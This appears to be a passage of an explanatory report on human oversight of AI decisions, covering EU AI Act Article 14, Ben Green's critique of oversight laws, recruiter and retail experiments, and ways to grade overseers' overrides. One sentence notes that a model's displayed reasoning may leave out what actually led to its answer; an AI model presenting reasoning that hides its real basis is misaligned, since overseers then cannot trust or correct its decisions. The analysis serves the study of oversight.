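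The company should tell half the staff that colleagues had tested the model, and the other half that outside specialists had tested it equally thoroughly. If the second group heard nothing about testing, the company couldn't tell whether people cared who had tested the model or only that somebody had. Colleagues and specialists would both have to test the model before the experiment started, so that both statements were true. The company could ask staff beforehand whose judgement they respect and choose the testers from those names.

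The claim about the combination then becomes a comparison of acceptance rates:

combined effect = (colleagues − specialists, workings hidden) − (colleagues − specialists, workings visible)

With the invented figures in the table, and specialists in place of "no colleagues involved", this difference between two differences is 20 percentage points if both conditions are necessary and zero under each of the other three explanations. It is hard to measure, because the company would need four times as many people to estimate it as precisely as the overall effect of colleagues' involvement. Ten allocators would be far too few, with only two or three in each group. Several retailers might have to run the experiment together, and they would do better to assign whole offices at random, since people who sit together would soon compare what they had heard.

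Acceptance alone would not show whether staff were accepting the right things. In a practice session with past weeks, where no store could suffer, the researchers could mix sound recommendations with ones that contain planted errors, and calculate:

discernment = share of sound recommendations accepted − share of faulty recommendations accepted

Suppose hearing that colleagues have tested a model raises acceptance of its sound recommendations from 60% to 75%, and of its faulty ones from 30% to 45%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points, so staff trust the model more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. Another group could read a short report of the errors colleagues had found. If the report helps, this group should accept more sound recommendations and fewer faulty ones, at least for the kinds of error it describes. It might make people less careful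 about other kinds, because a list of known faults can seem complete.

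## What does this mean for human oversight of AI decisions?

A retailer lets allocators overrule a model hoping they will improve on it. When software helps decide who gets a job or a loan, lawmakers often require that someone can overrule it, mainly to protect applicants. Human oversight means that a person can check, override or stop an AI system's decisions. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out what that person should be able to do.

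### What European law will require

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which do not include software that allocates handbags. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), high-risk systems include those used in education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply these systems must enable overseers to:

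- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, which is automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular case
- stop it safely

How far these duties go depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it.

The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that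 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. A company preparing for Article 14 therefore has no official standard for good oversight.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they loosened some related rules. A system already on the market when the rules take effect can usually stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Employers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must support staff in developing that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

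Article 14 of the EU AI Act seems to be based on the assumption that people who understand a system will overrule it only when it is wrong. Tapestry's allocators could follow how the simple model worked and were free to reject its recommendations, but their overrides made results worse. Article 14 requires overseers to be aware of automation bias but contains no warning about overruling a good system too often.

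The wording of Article 14 is better than this criticism suggests. It requires overseers to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", which is closer to knowing its scope than its mechanics. A list of a model's inputs, which describes its scope, has helped people make better predictions. Article 14 also says that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", which a regulator could read as requiring evidence that they can. *How to Test for Compliance* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. Tapestry's simple model would have failed such a study, though it might have passed a checklist.

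### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. An agency can avoid such a restriction by having an employee click "approve". Another 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

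The documents that called for meaningful involvement suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all other relevant information. Green argues that none of this reliably helps. Officials can already overrule algorithms in most high-stakes settings and tend to do it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

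Green's argument about blame would hold even if people were good at catching errors. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but more powerful people had decided to buy the system and use it in Detroit, and an overseer can end up answering for such a decision.

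Green would move the main safeguard to an earlier stage. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If officials would trust an algorithm only with frequent overrides, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

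Some of the evidence behind this critique now looks weaker. Green cites the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues to show that transparency makes people worse at correcting errors, but this did not happen in one of the four experiments, and a simple warning removed the effect in another. Green mentions Allegheny County's hotline workers as an exception, and there have since been others, including the loan evaluators and the merchants who corrected forecasts. It is therefore too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. But nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, so successful oversight can't be assumed either, and it still makes sense to ask an agency for evidence.

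### What a person can protect besides accuracy

Green also explains why people want oversight. An official can respond to circumstances the rules don't cover, whereas an algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. People may not learn that a decision about them came from software, which leaves them unable to challenge it.

Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses a woman a loan because its records show a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. Even if the algorithm is right about 95% of applicants, she has a strong claim to a hearing from someone who can look at her evidence and change the decision. Because she has information the algorithm lacks, an override in her favour is much more likely to be right than one based on an employee's hunch.

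Her claim does not require an employee to approve every other decision the bank makes. A right to appeal and a routine check are separate safeguards. Most of the evidence that people overrule algorithms badly comes from routine decisions, so abolishing appeals because of it would be a mistake.

Appeals have weaknesses too. Green points out that they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use them. The woman can't say that the debt isn't hers if the bank never tells her why it refused the loan. Appeals also reveal only errors that somebody wants to complain about. If the bank wrongly approves a man who can't afford the repayments, he is unlikely to appeal, so the bank has to look for those errors itself.

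Responsibility can also lead people to interfere too much. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people who are legally or ethically responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, and just approving the AI's answer feels wrong even when it would be best. Green describes European and British guidance that adds to this pressure, because a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Someone who reviews a very accurate system then has to reject good recommendations to prove they are paying attention.

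In-Mind still opposes removing people, because the results could then never be better than the AI's. It suggests the AI could decide cases where its confidence is high and people tend to struggle, and refer a case to a person when its confidence is low or that person is good at such cases. Reviewers would then have fewer cases and better reasons to disagree. This division works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which an employer would have to test.

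### When a better AI gets less attention

Automation bias can make a person miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Paying less attention to a good system can be sensible, though it may look like laziness. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) used a mathematical model to show how this reduced attention could cause a better AI to lead to worse decisions.

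In a simplified version, a recruiter gains 1 point for a correct decision. Checking a CV carefully takes effort worth 0.2 points and always reveals the right answer, so the recruiter checks when the AI's chance of error is above 20%. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter checks every CV and makes no mistakes. A more accurate AI, wrong 15% of the time, leads the recruiter to check nothing and get 15% of decisions wrong.

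Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so the researcher knew who was good at mathematics. Recruiters worked with either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was, practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

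| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score that also counts confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI. So the evidence that the weaker AI made people work harder is clearer than the evidence that the better AI made them lazy.

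The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference in correct interview decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a score that rewarded confidence in correct decisions and penalized confidence in wrong ones, but that difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05).

Collins (2024) noted in *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time, when copying every recommendation would have made them right about 85% of the time. By that measure, they relied on the AI too little.

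The published figures allow a rough estimate of what went wrong. These recruiters followed the AI for about 74 of every 100 applications, so they overruled it for 26, although it was wrong about only 15. To finish at 74% accuracy, they must have corrected about 8 of its mistakes and spoiled about 18 of its correct recommendations:

85 + 8 − 18 ≈ 74

For the 75% AI, which recruiters followed only 53% of the time, the same calculation implies that they corrected about 24 of every 25 mistakes it made. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time without help, so it would be unwise to rely on the 53% figure.

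The mathematical model assumed that a careful recruiter always finds the right answer, but recruiters without AI were less accurate than either AI. Extra effort was therefore of little use unless it helped them recognize which recommendations were wrong. This experiment isn't enough reason for an employer to choose a worse AI to keep people alert. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", which may have affected how hard people worked.

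### Grading two overseers

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Overseer A overrules 200 of them, including 40 of the wrong ones. Overseer B overrules 20, including 15 of the wrong ones. Overruling a good recommendation creates an error. Overseer C also overrules 200, but picks them at random, and so catches 10 of the wrong ones on average. (All these numbers are invented.)

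| | Wrong recommendations missed | Good recommendations overruled | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Overseer A | 10 | 160 | 170 | 1,160 |
| Overseer B | 35 | 5 | 40 | 3,505 |
| Overseer C | 40 | 190 | 230 | 4,190 |

If both kinds of error matter equally, as they might for small shipments of handbags, only B is worth having as an overseer, because A more than triples the number of errors.

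Now suppose each recommendation is to send a patient home after a scan, and overruling it means ordering a second test. Missing an illness could easily be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary test. In that case A is much better than B, even though 160 of A's 200 overrides were unnecessary. A is better than B whenever a miss is more than 6.2 times as bad as an unnecessary test.

At 100 to 1, however, the hospital would do better by retesting all 1,000 patients. That would mean 950 unnecessary tests and no missed illnesses, for a total of 950 compared with A's 1,160. If the hospital can retest everyone, the AI is not saving it any work. If it can't, it should probably adjust the AI to clear fewer patients before deciding who reviews the results.

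An override rate alone can't show how well someone chooses which recommendations to overrule. A and C have the same rate, and C is choosing at random. B's rate of 2% might look like rubber-stamping to a regulator, although three-quarters of B's overrides are right. An employer needs to know the share of wrong recommendations that each person overrules (80% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C) and the share of good ones (17%, 0.5% and 20%). It also has to decide how serious each kind of error is, preferably before it sees anyone's results.

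To calculate these shares, the employer has to find out which recommendations were wrong, including those nobody questioned. B's 35 missed errors are all among the 980 recommendations B accepted. A careful check of 100 of those recommendations, chosen at random, would find three or four errors on average. A quicker method is to plant known errors among past cases, as a company can do to grade colleagues who test a model.

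Blocking overrides at random gave the clearest evidence about retailers' staff, but blocking a judge's override is hard to justify when the judge believes someone should go free. A court could instead ask several judges to decide the same past cases, some with the algorithm's advice and some without. No defendant would be affected, and the court would learn how the advice changes decisions, but not what a detained person would have done if released.

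An overseer could reduce total errors while increasing the errors that affect one group, so the employer should calculate the same shares for each group the system assesses. Green cites studies in which judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. For appeals, the employer should record whether people received reasons they could use, how long they waited, and how often the reviewer changed the decision.

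### When the person checking is more likely to be wrong

As AI improves, a good overseer who performs the same as before can start to do more harm than good. Suppose a new version of the AI makes only 5 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and B still catches 30% of wrong recommendations and overrules 0.5% of good ones. B now catches 1.5 errors on average and creates about 5, so the total rises from 5 to about 8.5. B is still worth having if a missed error does at least four times as much harm as a wrong override. Before the improvement, B was useful even if a missed error did only half as much harm as a wrong override.

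The AI of 2026 makes this a practical problem even in expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tools for searching and running code, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had set the problems, they found that Astra was right in each case and the experts' solutions contained subtle errors.

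An audit of older tests found the same thing on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 cases in which a model's answer to a question from a well-known set had been marked wrong. The model was wrong in 8 cases, the question or its official answer was faulty in 86, and the grading was wrong in 4.

If overseers had overruled the AI whenever it disagreed with the official answer, most of their overrides would have been mistakes, and an employer who graded them against the same answers would have praised them for it. When an expert and a strong AI disagree, someone should check the expert's work as carefully as the AI's. This is easier in physics, where redoing the calculation can settle the disagreement, than in hiring, where there may be no answer that anyone can check.

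People can still catch some errors in work they couldn't do themselves. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related research paper instead of the data specified in the question. A careful reader could notice this by comparing the question with the solution, much as Allegheny County's hotline workers compared a score with the family's records. Checking that an AI used the right facts may become more useful for overseers than judging whether its conclusion seems plausible.

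Chandra and colleagues also think that people still have to choose the problems and set the direction of research, because current systems have poor judgement about which questions are interesting. Oversight involves similar choices. In the recruiter experiment, the employer had decided to select software engineers by mathematical ability alone. Even a perfectly accurate AI could not have shown that this was a good criterion. Green's proposal to make an agency justify its use of an algorithm in advance addresses this kind of question, which a person who approves recommendations one at a time rarely gets to ask.

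Overseers can't fully rely on the reasoning that a model displays either, because it may leave out what actually led to the answer.

AI systems now carry out many tasks instead of only recommending what to do. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute looked back at Dell'Acqua's experiment and asked whether tools that complete long tasks by themselves will erode the skills and attention that oversight needs. People may also review an AI's work too late to change it. An allocator can change a shipment before it leaves the warehouse, but someone who reads an AI's report after it has sent 50 emails can't take back the bad ones. For such systems, which actions need approval in advance matters more than how often people object afterwards.

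### Loosening oversight in stages

Human review can also decrease as experience with a system grows. Suppose a health authority runs a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of products applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

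This would be a sensible design for a low-risk treatment. Doctors would spend most of their effort at the start, when they know least about how the AI behaves, and the limited list of products restricts the harm a mistake can do. The later sample keeps some checking in place after a run of good results, when people are most likely to stop.

The early stages can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious mistake among the first 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit falls to 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians notice every mistake. If they notice only half, perhaps because they see the AI's choice before forming their own opinion, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

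Some physicians could therefore choose a treatment for a sample of patients before seeing what the AI prescribed. They should also look at patients for whom the AI prescribed nothing, because reviewing only its prescriptions would miss anyone it wrongly turned away. The number of patients alone is a poor reason to relax the checks. The physicians' findings should be able to delay the next stage or send the pilot back to the previous one.

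### How far evidence from shops carries over

Allocating handbags is very different from deciding whether someone gets a loan or medical treatment. A bad shipment mostly costs the company money, and another delivery can often correct it. A person who wrongly loses a job or goes to jail suffers most of the harm from somebody else's mistake, and may never recover from it. The right balance between missing a model's errors and wrongly overriding it can therefore be completely different, and a rate of overriding that is too high at a retailer might be about right in a hospital.

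The psychology probably carries over to AI oversight better than the size of the effects. Loan officers and judges also receive surprising recommendations, think of explanations for them, and often don't learn whether an override was right. Evidence from bail hearings and hiring suggests that harmful overrides are common outside retail. But overconfident troubleshooting, as the Tapestry researchers describe it, depends on a model with few enough parts for someone to find a suspicious one. A large AI model has too many parts for that, but it can write a fluent explanation. The Tapestry experiment doesn't show whether reading one would make an overseer too ready to object or to agree.

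Tapestry's result also doesn't justify keeping an AI's reasons secret from the people it judges. Staff there accepted a black box more readily than a model they could understand, and because the model only decided where to send products, a retailer might reasonably care only about whether sales improved. But a woman refused a loan because her record wrongly lists someone else's debt needs to know the reason, or she can't correct the mistake. The bank could tell her without asking its employees to second-guess every decision.
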